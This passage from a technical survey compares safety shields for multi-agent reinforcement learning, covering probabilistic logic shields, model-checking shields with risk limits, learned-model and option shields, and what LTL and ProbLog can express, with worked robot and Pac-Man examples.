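The rewards match the other rows only if the counts combine both agents' results, so that each joint hunt is counted twice. The agents therefore made about 39 joint hunts per episode with the strong shield and about six with the weak shield. Without a shield, they made about one every 22 episodes.

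The strong shield is close to a complete strategy written by hand. In most positions it allows only one or two moves, so the high reward mainly shows that the strategy is good. The weak shield provides better evidence that a few rules can help agents learn. Its rules don't require agents to look for the stag, yet they hunted together over a hundred times as often as unshielded agents. The result was less reliable, with an average of 12.80 stags and a standard deviation of 7.41, and the agents hunted alone more often than before.

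In another experiment, Chatterji and Acar used the strong shield with two to five agents. Shielded teams of every size hunted stags, while unshielded teams mostly harvested plants. Sharing networks didn't solve this problem by itself, and unshielded agents that shared both the actor and the critic did worst of all, with very low rewards.

### Shielding only some agents

A designer may not control every agent in an environment, so it is useful to know whether a few shielded agents can change how the rest behave. Chatterji and Acar tested this in groups of five agents, shielding from none to all of them.

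In the public goods game, the shielded agents always had to contribute. The group contributed more as more agents had shields, and for average multiplication factors between 1 and 5 this also raised rewards. The effect was strongest when all agents shared both networks. With an average factor of 0.5, contributing loses money, but agents with shared networks still contributed the most.

The grid game gave similar results. More shields led to more stags, and when only two of the five agents had shields, groups that shared both networks already did much better than the other groups.

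Part of this increase is automatic, because the group totals include the shielded agents. If three of five agents have to contribute, the group's cooperation rate is at least 60% even if the other two learn nothing. Separate results for the unshielded agents would show more clearly how the shielded agents influence them.

A shielded agent can influence an unshielded one in two ways. The first is to change which action earns the unshielded agent more reward. In Stag-Hunt, if its partner always hunts stag, an unshielded agent gets 4 for hunting stag and 2 for hunting hare, so it has a good reason to hunt stag too. This doesn't work in the public goods game with five agents, because each coin an agent contributes returns f/5 coins to that agent, whatever the others do.

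The second way shielded agents can influence unshielded ones is through shared networks. If all agents use the same actor, they run a single policy, some with a shield and others without, so anything the shielded agents learn directly changes the unshielded agents' behavior. This requires a designer who trains the whole group, so it isn't available to one who sends a shielded robot among robots built by other companies.

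It isn't clear from the formulas how the shared actor learns to contribute. If a shield allows only one action, the shielded policy is the same whatever the network does, as long as the network gives that action some probability. Changing the network then affects neither the shielded policy nor its safety, so both of PLPG's training signals are zero. Chatterji and Acar state that the shielded agents still receive a learning signal. The program may penalise the base policy, rather than the shielded policy, for being unsafe. Or it may update the base policy as if the shielded actions had come from it, the mismatch that Huang and Ontañón studied in single agents. Either would teach the shared network to contribute.

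### What the safety guarantee compares

Chatterji and Acar also prove that the shielded joint policy is "at least as safe" as the base joint policy. By their definition, this means that shielding does not lower any agent's safety, as computed from its own program, in any state. The proof applies the single-agent theorem to each agent in turn.

They add that the joint policy becomes strictly safer whenever some agent's base policy isn't already completely safe. This claim is too strong, because a shield changes nothing when all of an agent's actions are equally risky, as in the 60/40 program above. It is correct if at least one agent can also choose between actions that differ in safety.

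The definition has a more serious limitation for teams because it leaves out the joint action. Whether two robots collide depends on what both do, but each program evaluates only one robot's choice. The guarantee would cover collisions if each program correctly predicted the other robot's action, but the definition doesn't require this.

### Two robots and two doors

Modelled safety can be far from real safety. Suppose two robots each choose between a left and a right door, and collide if they choose the same one. Robot 1 picks left with probability 0.9 and robot 2 picks left with probability 0.1. The probability that both go left is 0.9 × 0.1, and the probability that both go right is 0.1 × 0.9, so the collision rate is 18%.

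Both robots have the same shield, which gives the left door a 0.9 probability of being safe and the right door 0.1. Its designer assumed that the other robot usually goes right, which is true of robot 2 but not of robot 1.

For robot 1, the products are 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 for left and 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01 for right, so it now picks left with probability 0.81 / 0.82, or about 0.988. For robot 2, both products are 0.09, so it picks each door half the time. According to the programs, both robots have become safer:

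| | Before shielding | After shielding |
|---|---|---|
| Modelled safety of robot 1 | 0.82 | 0.89 |
| Modelled safety of robot 2 | 0.18 | 0.50 |
| Actual collision rate | 18% | 50% |

The theorem holds for each robot, but the pair collides almost three times as often. Training could make this worse. The safety penalty pushes both robots toward the left door, and if nothing else affected their policies, both would end up choosing it. Their modelled safety would then approach 0.9, the highest value the programs allow, even though they would collide nearly every time. A large enough penalty for actual collisions could prevent this, but the agents would then learn safety from accidents, which the shield was supposed to avoid.

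### Adding a rule about the other agent

The shields need to take the other robot's intentions into account. Suppose the robots send each other their base policies at every step. Robot 2's program can then include robot 1's policy as a fact, with a rule that forbids choosing the same door:

```
0.9::other(left); 0.1::other(right).
unsafe :- act(Door), other(Door).
safe :- \+ unsafe.
```

Robot 2's left door now has a safety of 0.1 and its right door 0.9. Robot 1's program contains the corresponding facts about robot 2, and its ratings stay the same. After reweighting, robot 1 goes left and robot 2 goes right, each with probability 0.988, and the collision rate falls from 18% to about 2.4%. In this two-door game, shields with accurate information about the other robot's base policy never raise the collision rate.

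The remaining collisions occur because the robots still draw their actions separately. A central program could apply the same rule to the joint action and rule out both collisions. Each robot would go through each door exactly as often as with the two separate shields, but their choices would be coordinated.

Exchanging policies also doesn't help enough if the robots have the same preference. If both pick left with probability 0.9, they collide 82% of the time. The rule makes each robot pick left or right with equal probability, which only reduces the collision rate to 50%. This is the lowest rate possible for two robots that follow identical policies and choose independently.

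The two robots need to decide which one adapts to the other. Robot 1 could draw its action first and announce it. Robot 2's program would then include the announced door as a fact with probability 1, and robot 2 would always take the other door, provided its base policy gives that door nonzero probability. Only one robot should react. If both planned to go left and both reacted to the other's announcement, both would switch to the right door and collide there.

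With a fixed promise, as in the contracts of Adalat and colleagues, the robots would not need to communicate at every step. Robot 1 could commit to the left door, and robot 2's program would include this commitment as a fact. To enforce the promise, robot 1's program has to give the right door a safety of exactly zero, because robot 1 could still choose that door if the shield only made it less likely. This turns that part of the probabilistic logic shield into a hard filter.

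## Probabilistic shields that look ahead

The probabilistic logic shields in the last two sections mostly evaluate the next step. The earlier shields built from temporal formulas look further ahead but don't account for how likely each event is. Researchers have tried to combine lookahead with probabilities, some by adding probabilities to temporal shields and others by adding lookahead to logic programs.

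### Two methods with similar names

The term "probabilistic shield" covers two methods. One uses model checking to compute how likely each action is to lead to a violation, given a Markov model of the environment and a temporal formula. The other is the probabilistic logic shield from the last two sections. Yang and colleagues draw this distinction and present it as an advantage that their program doesn't require a full model.

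| | Shield from model checking | Probabilistic logic shield |
|---|---|---|
| The designer supplies | A Markov model and a temporal formula | Safety rules and a few facts about the current state |
| The probability describes | A violation within a set number of steps | Usually the safety of the next step |
| The shield then | Blocks actions that are too risky | Reweights all actions |

The last row describes only a convention. A designer could also reweight a policy with probabilities from a model checker, or block every action for which a logic program computes a safety probability below 0.9.

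### Computing the risk of each action

Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues (2020), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Probabilistic Shields*, consider one learning agent that moves among others, such as Pac-Man among ghosts. They build the shield in four steps:

1. They watch the other agents in small test maps and count how often each one moves in each direction, depending on roughly where the learning agent is.
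2. They turn these frequencies into a Markov decision process that contains only what matters for safety, namely everyone's position and whose turn it is. Leaving out the dots that Pac-Man collects shrinks one model from about 10⁵⁰ states to 10¹².
3. For each action, a model checker computes the lowest possible probability of a violation within the next ten steps. This is the risk that remains if the agent takes the action and then behaves as safely as it can.
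4. The shield compares this risk with that of the safest action in the same state. It allows the action if δ times its risk is no greater than the lowest risk, where δ is a number between 0 and 1.

If the safest action has a risk of 2%, the shield allows actions with a risk of up to 4% when δ = 0.5, and up to 20% when δ = 0.1. Because the threshold is relative, the agent always has at least one action left, even in a state where every action is dangerous. But if the safest action has no risk, the shield blocks every action with any risk unless δ is exactly 0.

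The formula can be any LTL safety formula. If it depends on history, as the deadline for granting a request does, the designer adds the automaton's state to the model, and the model checker computes the probability of reaching "broken".

The ten-step limit keeps the computation manageable and prevents the shield from becoming too strict. If an agent faces an unavoidable risk of 0.1% at every step, it has a 1% chance of a violation within ten steps but is almost certain to have one within 10,000. Over an unlimited future, every action would then look equally bad.

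The table shows how often Pac-Man won during 300 training episodes.

| Map | Ghosts | Wins without shield | Wins with shield | Time to compute the shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 × 7 | 1 | 4% | 84% | 10 minutes |
| 17 × 6 | 2 | 4% | 40% | 18 minutes |
| 17 × 10 | 3 | 1% | 7% | 1 hour |
| 27 × 25 | 4 | 0% | 0% | 5.5 hours |

The shield also raised the average score on every map. Jansen and colleagues attribute the low win rates with three or four ghosts to the ten-step horizon, which is too short for the agent to avoid being surrounded.

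Another simplification may contribute. To save time, the method computes the risk from each ghost separately and then combines the results. Suppose Pac-Man is in a corridor with a ghost at each end. It could escape either ghost alone by running the other way, so each risk is low on its own, but it can't escape both.

Könighofer and colleagues use an absolute limit on risk instead of a relative one. In their test, a drone delivers a package in gusty wind, and the shield blocks actions whose risk of a crash within 20 steps exceeds the limit. With limits of 3% and 5%, the drone learned faster and received more reward than with no shield or with a limit of zero, which forced it to take a long route around a building.

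### Why small risks add up

These shields check each action separately, so they do not limit the total risk of a run. Könighofer and colleagues illustrate this with an agent that takes four steps and may have at most a 10% chance of a violation overall. At each step, it can choose a safe action or one with a 10% risk. The shield allows the risky action at the first step because the agent stays within the limit if it takes only safe actions afterwards. The shield allows the risky action at each later step for the same reason, because it does not count the risk the agent has already taken. An agent that takes the risky action all four times has a 34% chance of a violation.

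Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026), in *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs*, ask what a shield could guarantee instead. They start from two properties of hard shields:

- **Strong safety:** whatever policy the agent follows, the shielded policy stays within the risk limit.
- **Strong permissiveness:** if a policy already stays within the limit, the shield never changes it.

A hard shield has both properties when the limit is zero. Heck and colleagues prove that, for every limit strictly between 0 and 1, there are environments in which no shield has both.

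A variation on their example shows why. A robot enters the left or the right corridor with equal probability. Each corridor has a safe route and a shortcut with a 20% risk of a crash, and the limit for the whole run is 10%. A policy that takes the shortcut only in the left corridor, or only in the right, has a total risk of 0.5 × 0.2 = 10%, which is acceptable. A policy that takes the shortcut in both corridors has a risk of 20%.

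If the robot chooses the shortcut in the left corridor, whether this is acceptable depends on what it would have done in the right corridor, which the shield can't observe. The shield breaks the limit if it allows both shortcuts, but interferes with an acceptable policy if it blocks either one.

### What a shield can guarantee

Heck and colleagues then construct shields that give up part of one property or the other.

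The optimistic shield assumes that the robot would have behaved as safely as possible in the corridor it did not enter. It adds up the extra risk the robot takes and restricts the robot to the safest actions when the total would otherwise exceed the limit. In the example, it allows both shortcuts, so the overall risk can reach 20%. This shield never interferes with an acceptable policy, but it can't guarantee that the risk stays within the limit.

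The pessimistic shield assumes the most dangerous behaviour in the other corridor, so it blocks both shortcuts. This guarantees that the limit is met but uses none of the risk the designer was willing to accept. In the experiments, it was about as strict as a hard shield.

Heck and colleagues use the term saturated shields for those between these two. A saturated shield guarantees the limit, but allowing any further policy would break that guarantee. One allows the shortcut only on the left, and another allows it only on the right. Both are safe, but they favour different behaviour.

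Saturated shields always exist, but there is no general algorithm for computing one. Heck and colleagues approach them step by step. They start with a shield that allows only the safest actions, then go through a record of the agent's choices, each with the history that led to it. They add a choice to the shield if allowing it would keep the worst possible total risk within the limit. The order matters because a choice added early uses up some of the allowed risk, which a later and more useful choice might need.

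The record can come from a log file, or the shield can be extended while the agent is running. In the second case, the updates have to wait until the end of each episode. If the shield updated immediately, it would allow the shortcut in whichever corridor the robot entered first. The robot could then take a shortcut in either case, with a total risk of 20%.

The table shows results for agents that pursue reward and ignore safety. Each cell gives the risk of a violation and, in brackets, the share of the agent's choices that the shield allowed. The "stepwise" shield modifies Jansen and colleagues' rule to use a fixed margin above the lowest risk, because the original rule behaved like a hard shield in these environments.

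| Environment and limit | No shield | Hard shield | Stepwise shield | Built while running | Built from a log |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power management, 5% | 47.9% | 0% (77%) | 47.9% (100%) | 4.7% (84%) | 5.0% (85%) |
| Small drone map, 5% | 24.0% | 0% (21%) | 0.1% (21%) | 4.9% (25%) | 5.0% (26%) |
| Small drone map, 20% | 24.0% | 0% (21%) | 24.0% (100%) | 16.0% (54%) | 20.0% (66%) |
| Large drone map, 20% | 91.2% | 0% (16%) | 13.9% (92%) | 19.7% (73%) | 20.0% (74%) |

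The stepwise shield breaks the limit in two of these rows. In the last row it happens to stay within the limit while allowing more choices than the guaranteed shields, so a designer who can test the final agent may still prefer it. The guaranteed shields gain little over a hard shield if the agent behaves erratically. When the agent acted at random on the small drone map, the shield built from a log allowed 72% of choices, the same as a hard shield, probably because random behaviour seldom repeats a history.

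These shields need more memory than a stepwise one, up to about 430 megabytes, and on the small drone map the version built at run time answered about 700 queries per second instead of 2,600. Shields that ignore the history are often smaller but usually stricter. The guarantee requires a complete and correct Markov model. *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Belardinelli and Goodall) obtains strict guarantees during training by a different method that scales better than linear programming, but it too requires knowing the dynamics that matter for safety.

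### Learning the model while using the shield

*Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that needs only part of the model in advance. The designer has to know which states can follow each action, but not how likely each of those states is. The program estimates these probabilities from the agent's experience and recomputes the shield every 1,000 episodes.

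When the program has little data, it describes each probability by an interval. Suppose it estimates an action's risk at between 10% and 30%, and the limit is 20%. A robust shield uses the upper end and blocks the action, while an optimistic shield uses the lower end and allows it. As the agent gathers data, the intervals shrink and the two shields become more alike.

A robust shield can keep blocking safe actions, because it blocks actions it has little data on and so prevents the agent from learning that they are safe. Brorholt and colleagues therefore let the agent ignore the shield in 5% of its steps and choose at random from all actions. When they removed this exception, agents in two of the five test environments failed to find better routes. But with the exception, the shield can't rule out violations during training, even if its estimates are correct.

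By default, the shield requires a 95% chance of staying safe for the next 100 steps. If no action meets this requirement, the shield allows those within one percentage point of the safest. The effect of the horizon is clearest in two environments. In "crossroads", the agent chooses between a safe road and a more rewarding but dangerous one, then follows the chosen road for 100 steps. In "gravity", the agent earns rewards at checkpoints near a gravity well that can pull it in.

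| Steps ahead | Crossroads, unsafe episodes | Crossroads, reward | Gravity, unsafe episodes | Gravity, reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 40.1% | 9.57 | 47.1% | 24.61 |
| 50 | 40.1% | 9.57 | 13.2% | 19.36 |
| 100 | 0.0% | 5.12 | 4.0% | 8.27 |
| 200 | 0.0% | 5.12 | 1.5% | 1.24 |

Without a shield, 99.2% of episodes in "gravity" were unsafe. A shield with the true probabilities reduced this to 4.5% and still allowed a reward of 19.86. The learned shield with the same horizon was about as safe, but the agent earned less than half as much reward. The difference is roughly the reward lost here by not knowing the probabilities.

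In a third environment, an aircraft has to avoid another that changes altitude at random. The final policy was unsafe in 8.3% of episodes, although the shield's limit was 5% and its horizon covered the whole episode. By the shield's estimates, usually no action was within the limit, so it fell back on those with the lowest estimated risk. It also tended to keep the agent on a familiar route, because less familiar routes had wider intervals and were therefore rated as more dangerous.

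### Adding memory to a logic program

A logic program can look ahead if its rules describe several future steps, but this quickly became slow in the Pac-Man example. The designer also has to describe how the other agents move.

Another possibility is to give the program the state of a safety automaton. Yang and colleagues' programs already have a place for facts about the current situation, and the automaton's state can be one of them. Suppose robot 1 is in the corridor and robot 2 has just requested it. Under the formula with the deadline, robot 1 has to leave at the next step. Leaving works 95% of the time:

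```
% Policy
0.7::act(stay); 0.3::act(leave).

% State of the safety automaton
state(waiting).

% Effect of the action
0.95::grant :- act(leave).

% Safety rules
broken :- state(waiting), \+ grant.
safe :- \+ broken.
```

"Stay" has a safety of 0 and "leave" has a safety of 0.95, so the shielded robot always leaves. If the automaton is in "idle" instead, both actions are safe and the policy remains at 0.7 and 0.3.

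The program can also handle uncertainty about the automaton's state. If a noisy sensor detected the request with probability 0.8, the designer can replace the fact with `0.8::state(waiting); 0.2::state(idle).` "Stay" is then safe with probability 0.2 and "leave" with probability 0.96, and the shielded robot leaves with probability 0.67. Updating these probabilities is harder if sensor errors last for several steps, because the readings are then not independent.

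No published shield appears to use an automaton in this way. The closest is probably Chatterji and Acar's shield for Stag-Hunt, whose facts summarise each agent's last 50 actions.

An automaton gives the program memory but, as the cliff example showed, doesn't let it look ahead. For that, the program would also need the risk of each combination of automaton state and action. A model checker could compute these risks in advance, and the designer could enter them in the rules as probabilities. This would combine the two kinds of probabilistic shield but would again require a Markov model.

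### Shielding several steps at once

Ascari and colleagues look ahead without such a model by shielding options instead of single actions. An option is a behaviour that lasts several steps, such as "drive to the next intersection on the right". The agent chooses an option, follows it to the end, then chooses another. The shield multiplies the probability of each option by the probability that the whole option is safe, then rescales the results as usual.

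An option is safe if all its steps are safe. If it takes three steps with safety 0.9 each, its safety is 0.9³, or about 0.73. When the outcome of a step is uncertain, the safety of the option is the average of such products over all the ways it could unfold. Ascari and colleagues write this as a recursion:

P(safe | s, o) = E[ P(safe | s, a) · (β(s′) + (1 − β(s′)) · P(safe | s′, o)) ].

Here s is the current state, o is the option, a is its next action, s′ is the state that follows, and β(s′) is the probability that the option ends in s′. If the option ends there, only the safety of the current step counts. Otherwise, that safety is multiplied by the safety of the remaining steps.

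The logic program gives the safety of each step, and a second component, the safety critic, learns the safety of whole options from experience. Suppose the critic's estimate for an option in the current cell is 0.9, the next step has a safety of 0.95, and the critic's estimate for the rest of the option is 0.8. The target is then 0.95 × 0.8 = 0.76, so with a learning rate of 0.1 the estimate falls from 0.9 to 0.886. After many such updates, a danger at the end of a street lowers the estimate at the start of the street. Ascari and colleagues prove that this recursion has exactly one solution if every option ends within a fixed number of steps.

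The safety of an option doesn't depend on how often the agent chooses it, so the critic can learn from data collected under any policy and can train before the agent or alongside it. Training the critic first makes the agent safer later, but collecting the data may involve unsafe driving, which matters outside a simulator.

The tests took place in LogiCity, a simulated city, where the agent had one option for each direction. On the larger map, it had to avoid a military zone and, during school hours, pedestrians on the shortest route. An agent with a shield on single steps had few violations but never learned to reach its goal. An agent with the option shield did reach the goal. With a pretrained critic, it had almost no violations, and with a critic that learned during training, it had 87% fewer violations than an unshielded agent with the same options.

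On the smaller map, the agent sometimes has to repeat its last move, so it needs to stop well before it reaches the pedestrians. Both kinds of shielded agent learned to reach the goal there. The option shield led to 75% fewer violations than the single-step shield, or 98% fewer with a pretrained critic. Some of this difference may come from the options themselves, which make the task easier to learn. But the option shield also led to 80% fewer violations, or 99% fewer with pretraining, than an agent that used the same options and treated safety as a constraint on its learning objective.

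The foresight extends only to the end of the current option, so an option can be safe and still leave the car at an intersection where every route onward is dangerous. The designer also has to provide the options, and the agent can't abandon one halfway if a pedestrian steps out. The tests used noise-free sensors, so they give little evidence of how well the critic handles uncertain readings.

### Temporal formulas inside a logic program

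A logic program can also do the model checking itself. *Model Checking with Probabilistic Tabled Logic Programming* (Gorlin, Ramakrishnan and Smolka, 2012) expresses both the Markov model and the meaning of the temporal operators as clauses. A query then returns the probability that a formula holds.

ProbLog can't answer many of these queries because it needs each query to have a finite number of explanations, which are combinations of random outcomes that make the query true. Suppose a robot at a door gets through with probability 0.3 at each step, breaks down with probability 0.2, and waits to try again with probability 0.5. It can get through on the first attempt (probability 0.3), the second (0.5 × 0.3), the third (0.5² × 0.3) and so on, so "eventually through" has infinitely many explanations.

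Gorlin and colleagues' algorithm represents the whole series with a small set of grammar rules. Because the robot is in the same situation after each wait, the probability x of getting through satisfies x = 0.3 + 0.5x, which gives x = 0.6. The algorithm builds and solves such equations.

This approach can handle PCTL*, a probabilistic extension of LTL, and more expressive logics. In the reported experiments, the resulting model checkers were competitive with specialised ones. According to *AppLP* (2017), a record of talks on logic programming, the approach also produced the first realistic model checkers for some expressive languages, including languages for multi-agent systems.

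This work shows that a probabilistic logic program can evaluate temporal formulas over runs of unlimited length, so logic programming itself does not limit today's logic shields to a short horizon. But the program needs the complete Markov model, and no agent learns in these experiments. Using the method as a shield would still require making it fast enough to run at every step. Training a policy through it, as PLPG does, would also require passing gradients through the equations.

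### From one learner to several

Almost all of these methods have only been tried with one learning agent:

| Method | Learning agents in the tests | Other agents |
|---|---|---|
| Stepwise shields (Jansen and colleagues) | One | Ghosts or forklifts with fixed random behaviour |
| Shields with a guaranteed limit (Heck and colleagues) | One | Part of the model |
| Learned Markov model (Brorholt and colleagues) | One | One aircraft that moves at random |
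| Logic program that describes future steps (Yang and colleagues) | One | Ghosts |
| Action history as facts (Chatterji and Acar) | Two | None |
| Automaton state as a fact | Not tried | – |
| Option shields (Ascari and colleagues) | One | Pedestrians |
| Model checking in a logic program (Gorlin and colleagues) | None | – |

The main obstacle is non-stationarity. In the corridor example from the background section, robot B's chance of driving in rises from 10% to 60% as it learns. A shield built on B's old behaviour would still estimate the risk of A entering at 10%. Re-estimating the model corrects this slowly. After 1,000 observations of the old behaviour and 100 of the new, the estimate is still about 15%. Brorholt and colleagues' method assumes the true probabilities never change.

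A central shield could avoid this problem by treating the whole team as one agent that chooses joint actions. The other learners would then no longer be part of the environment, and Heck and colleagues' guarantee would apply to the team without a new proof. But this would bring back the drawbacks of a central shield.

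## What each language can express

Gorlin and colleagues' model checkers use logic programs that can evaluate temporal formulas over runs of any length, but most probabilistic logic shields evaluate only the next step. We therefore need to compare both what the two languages can express in theory and how designers use them.

### The limits of LTL

LTL can express exactly the properties of infinite traces that first-order logic can. A first-order sentence can refer to individual steps, the propositions true at them, and the order of the steps. For example, the request formula becomes "for every step with a request, there is a step with a grant at the same time or later". Boker, Lehtinen and Sickert (2022), in *On the Translation of Automata to Linear Temporal Logic*, list several equivalent formalisms, including star-free regular expressions, which lack the usual operator for unlimited repetition.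 *A first-order logic characterization of safety and co-safety languages* (2022) gives the same correspondence for finite traces.

Büchi automata can express more than LTL. Suppose a lamp must be green at steps 0, 2, 4 and so on, and may be green or red at the steps in between. An automaton can check this but no LTL formula can express it, as with De Giacomo and Vardi's traces of even length. Wolper proved in *Temporal Logic Can Be More Expressive* (1983) that temporal logic cannot express some properties that are easy to state with regular expressions.

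An extension of Wolper's theorem, which Boker and colleagues also prove, shows why. If a formula nests its temporal operators n deep, it has the same truth value on two traces that differ only in whether a block repeats i or j times, as long as i and j are both greater than n. Suppose a lamp is green for i steps, red for one step, and then green forever. Counting from 0, the red step is number i, so the lamp meets the requirement if i is 7 and violates it if i is 6. A formula nested five deep has the same truth value in both cases, so it is wrong in one of them. Formulas with deeper nesting fail in the same way at larger values of i.

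LTL can still count up to a fixed number, as in "robot 1 crosses at most three times". It can also require the lamp to alternate strictly between green and red, because the lamp's current colour then determines the next one.

Finite automata also cannot express frequencies. For example, no finite automaton accepts exactly the traces in which two robots each go first half the time. Suppose a Büchi automaton with fewer than m states accepts the trace in which robot 1 goes first m times, then robot 2 goes first m times, and so on forever. The automaton must visit some state twice while reading each block of robot 1's turns. If we repeat the loop between those two visits once more in every such block, the automaton still accepts the resulting trace, but robot 1 now goes first more than half the time.

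An LTL formula also cannot contain probabilities, because it is either true or false of a trace, so designers have to add them outside the formula. Hammond and colleagues maximise the probability that a formula holds. Adalat and colleagues, in their work on rational strategies, write P≥0.8[φ] to require that φ holds with probability at least 0.8. Their grammar allows P only at the front, so it cannot express "robot 1 always stays in states from which it has an 80% chance of crossing", which needs a probability inside "always".

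### What logic programs add

Yang and colleagues describe ProbLog as Turing equivalent, meaning that it can express any computation. This power depends on function symbols, which build new terms from existing ones. In the following rules, `s(N)` stands for the number after N:

```
even(0).
even(s(s(N))) :- even(N).
broken :- even(N), red(N).
```

The first two rules define the even numbers, and the third states the lamp requirement that LTL cannot express. Because terms can grow without limit, a program can also describe the unlimited tape of a Turing machine. However, some queries never finish, and no algorithm can identify all of them in advance.

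Existing shields use very little of this power, so in practice they express less about time than LTL does, although their language can express more. Their programs describe a fixed set of objects and actions, so their queries always finish. Even the Pac-Man and Stag-Hunt programs cover only a few future steps or a short record of past actions.

They have two practical advantages over LTL. One is that probabilities can appear anywhere in the program, including in facts about the present. The other is that rules can contain variables, which makes it easy to describe relations between objects:

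```
unsafe :- on(X), on(Y), X \= Y.
blocked(X) :- waits_for(X, Y), on(Y).
blocked(X) :- waits_for(X, Y), blocked(Y).
```

The first rule forbids any two robots from being on a bridge together. The other two find every robot stuck in a queue, however long the queue is. Standard LTL has no variables for objects, so a designer would need to list all 45 pairs in a team of ten and rewrite the formula for each new team size.

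Researchers have also extended LTL with formulas that can compare real numbers, such as speeds and distances. Kim, Corsi and colleagues (2024) use such an extension in *Realizable Continuous-Space Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*. One of their rules forbids a robot from returning to the same region within a fixed number of steps, so the shield has to keep a record of where the robot has been.

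This extension has a drawback similar to that of function symbols. If formulas can refer freely to earlier values, a program that checks whether the shield always has a safe action may run forever. Kim and colleagues avoid this by allowing only formulas for which the current state and action determine all the relevant next values.

### A single-lane bridge in both languages

Two robots share a bridge that has room for only one of them. The designer has four requirements:

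- The robots are never on the bridge together.
- A robot that waits eventually crosses.
- The sensor that detects the other robot is right 90% of the time.
- Each robot goes first about half the time.

LTL can state two of these exactly:

```
G ¬(on1 ∧ on2)
G (wait1 → F cross1) ∧ G (wait2 → F cross2)
```

Here "on1" means that robot 1 is on the bridge, and "cross1" becomes true when it reaches the other side.

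An LTL formula cannot express that a sensor is right 90% of the time, so that probability belongs in the model of the environment. G (report ↔ on2) means that the sensor is never wrong, and putting P≥0.9 in front requires at least 90% of runs to be free of errors. A sensor that is right 90% of the time with independent errors does not meet that requirement over ten steps, because only 35% of its runs are free of errors.

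A designer can specify turn-taking in LTL as G F first1 ∧ G F first2, which means that each robot goes first infinitely often. But this also holds if robot 1 goes first 99 times out of 100. LTL can instead require the robots to alternate every time, which guarantees equal shares but is stricter than the original requirement.

Now consider a logic program for robot 1:

```
% Policy of robot 1
0.7::act(enter); 0.3::act(wait).

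% Bridge and sensor
0.5::on(r2).
0.9::correct.
report :- on(r2), correct.
report :- \+ on(r2), \+ correct.

% Safety rules
on(r1) :- act(enter).
unsafe :- on(r1), on(r2).
safe :- \+ unsafe.
```

The program includes the sensor's reliability explicitly and can use it for inference. Given a report that robot 2 is on the bridge, the probability that it is there is 0.45 / (0.45 + 0.05) = 0.9. This equals the sensor's reliability only because robot 2 is on the bridge half the time. If it were there 10% of the time, the probability would fall to 0.5.

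The safety rules cover one step. "Eventually crosses" has no counterpart here because no single step can violate it. The designer can replace it with a deadline by adding a fact that records how long robot 1 has waited:

```
unsafe :- waited(N), N >= 5, act(wait).
```

But this rule is dangerous, because waiting has a safety of 0 after five steps. If the sensor reports robot 2 on the bridge, entering has a safety of 0.1, so the shielded robot always enters and has a 90% chance of meeting robot 2. In this program, a missed deadline is as bad as a collision. Putting `0.2::` in front of the rule raises the safety of waiting to 0.8, and the robot then enters with probability 0.23. The designer must choose this number, much as Almanac's designer must choose weights for the formulas.

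The program can handle turns by including a record of who went first, as in Chatterji and Acar's shield, and lowering the chance that a robot goes first again if it has done so too often. If a central program controls both robots, it can instead toss a fair coin at each crossing, written `0.5::first(r1); 0.5::first(r2).` This requires no record of past turns, but over ten crossings, the chance that each robot goes first four to six times is only about 66%.

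| Requirement | LTL formula | Probabilistic logic shield |
|---|---|---|
| Never both on the bridge | Directly, for the whole run | Directly, but only for the next step |
| Whoever waits eventually crosses | Directly | Cannot, but can state a deadline with extra memory |
| The sensor is right 90% of the time | Cannot, so it goes in the model | Directly |
| Each goes first about half the time | Cannot, but can require strict alternation | As a coin toss, or with a record of past turns |

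The robots may be unable to meet a requirement that a language can express. Any reading from this sensor can be wrong, so a hard shield that relied on it alone would make robot 1 wait forever, as at the doorway, and so break the second requirement.

### Safety at each step and over a whole run

When the sensor reports robot 2 on the bridge, entering has a safety of 0.1 and waiting has a safety of 1. The shield reweights the policy as follows:

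| Action | Base policy | Safety | Product | Shielded policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enter | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.07 | 0.19 |
| Wait | 0.3 | 1 | 0.30 | 0.81 |

The shielded robot enters with probability 0.07 / 0.37, or about 0.19. Robot 2 is on the bridge 90% of the time in this situation, so the risk of an unsafe entry is about 0.17, compared with 0.63 without the shield.

That is a large improvement for one choice. But if robot 1 faces ten such independent choices and its policy stays fixed, the probability of at least one unsafe entry is 1 − 0.83¹⁰, or about 85%. If the choices continue forever, an unsafe entry is almost certain.

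A requirement on the whole run, such as P≥0.95[G ¬(on1 ∧ on2)], limits the total risk instead. Meeting it over these ten choices requires a risk of at most about 0.5% per choice. With the same shield, the base policy could then enter only about 5% of the time, instead of 70%. Training with the safety penalty pushes the policy toward that rate, but the shield does not guarantee that the policy reaches it.

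Extending the program to cover all ten choices would not solve the problem. The choices are independent, so conditioning on safety in all ten gives the same policy as conditioning on each separately, and the robot still enters with probability 0.19 each time. Looking further ahead helps when an early action affects later danger, as in Pac-Man, but even then reweighting sets no upper limit on risk.

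An LTL formula provides no protection by itself either. It needs a method that enforces the limit, such as Heck and colleagues' shields.

### What a group can achieve

The formula G (wait1 → F cross1) specifies what should happen but not which robots can make it happen. Robot 1 cannot ensure it alone, because robot 2 could park on the bridge. Logic shields don't specify this either. They represent other agents by probabilities, such as 0.9 for "robot 2 is on the bridge", and have no operator for "whatever robot 2 does".

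Alternating-time temporal logic (ATL) has such an operator. The formula ⟨⟨C⟩⟩ψ means that the agents in group C have a strategy that makes ψ true whatever the others do. At the bridge, ⟨⟨1⟩⟩ (¬collide U cross1) is false, but ⟨⟨1, 2⟩⟩ (¬collide U cross1) is true, because the two robots can cooperate.

*Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Alternating-Time Logic*, by Hahn, Perez and colleagues, uses reinforcement learning to check formulas of this kind. In one example, two robots push a carriage in opposite directions around a circular track with three positions. If both push or both wait, the carriage stays where it is. Robot 0 cannot force the carriage to reach position 1, because robot 1 can always copy its action. But robot 0 can keep the carriage away from position 1 by waiting at position 0 and pushing at position 2.

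Both answers change if each push fails with probability 0.01. Either robot can then wait for the other's push to fail, and so eventually force the carriage into every position. The learning algorithm found the correct answers for both versions within 1,000 episodes.

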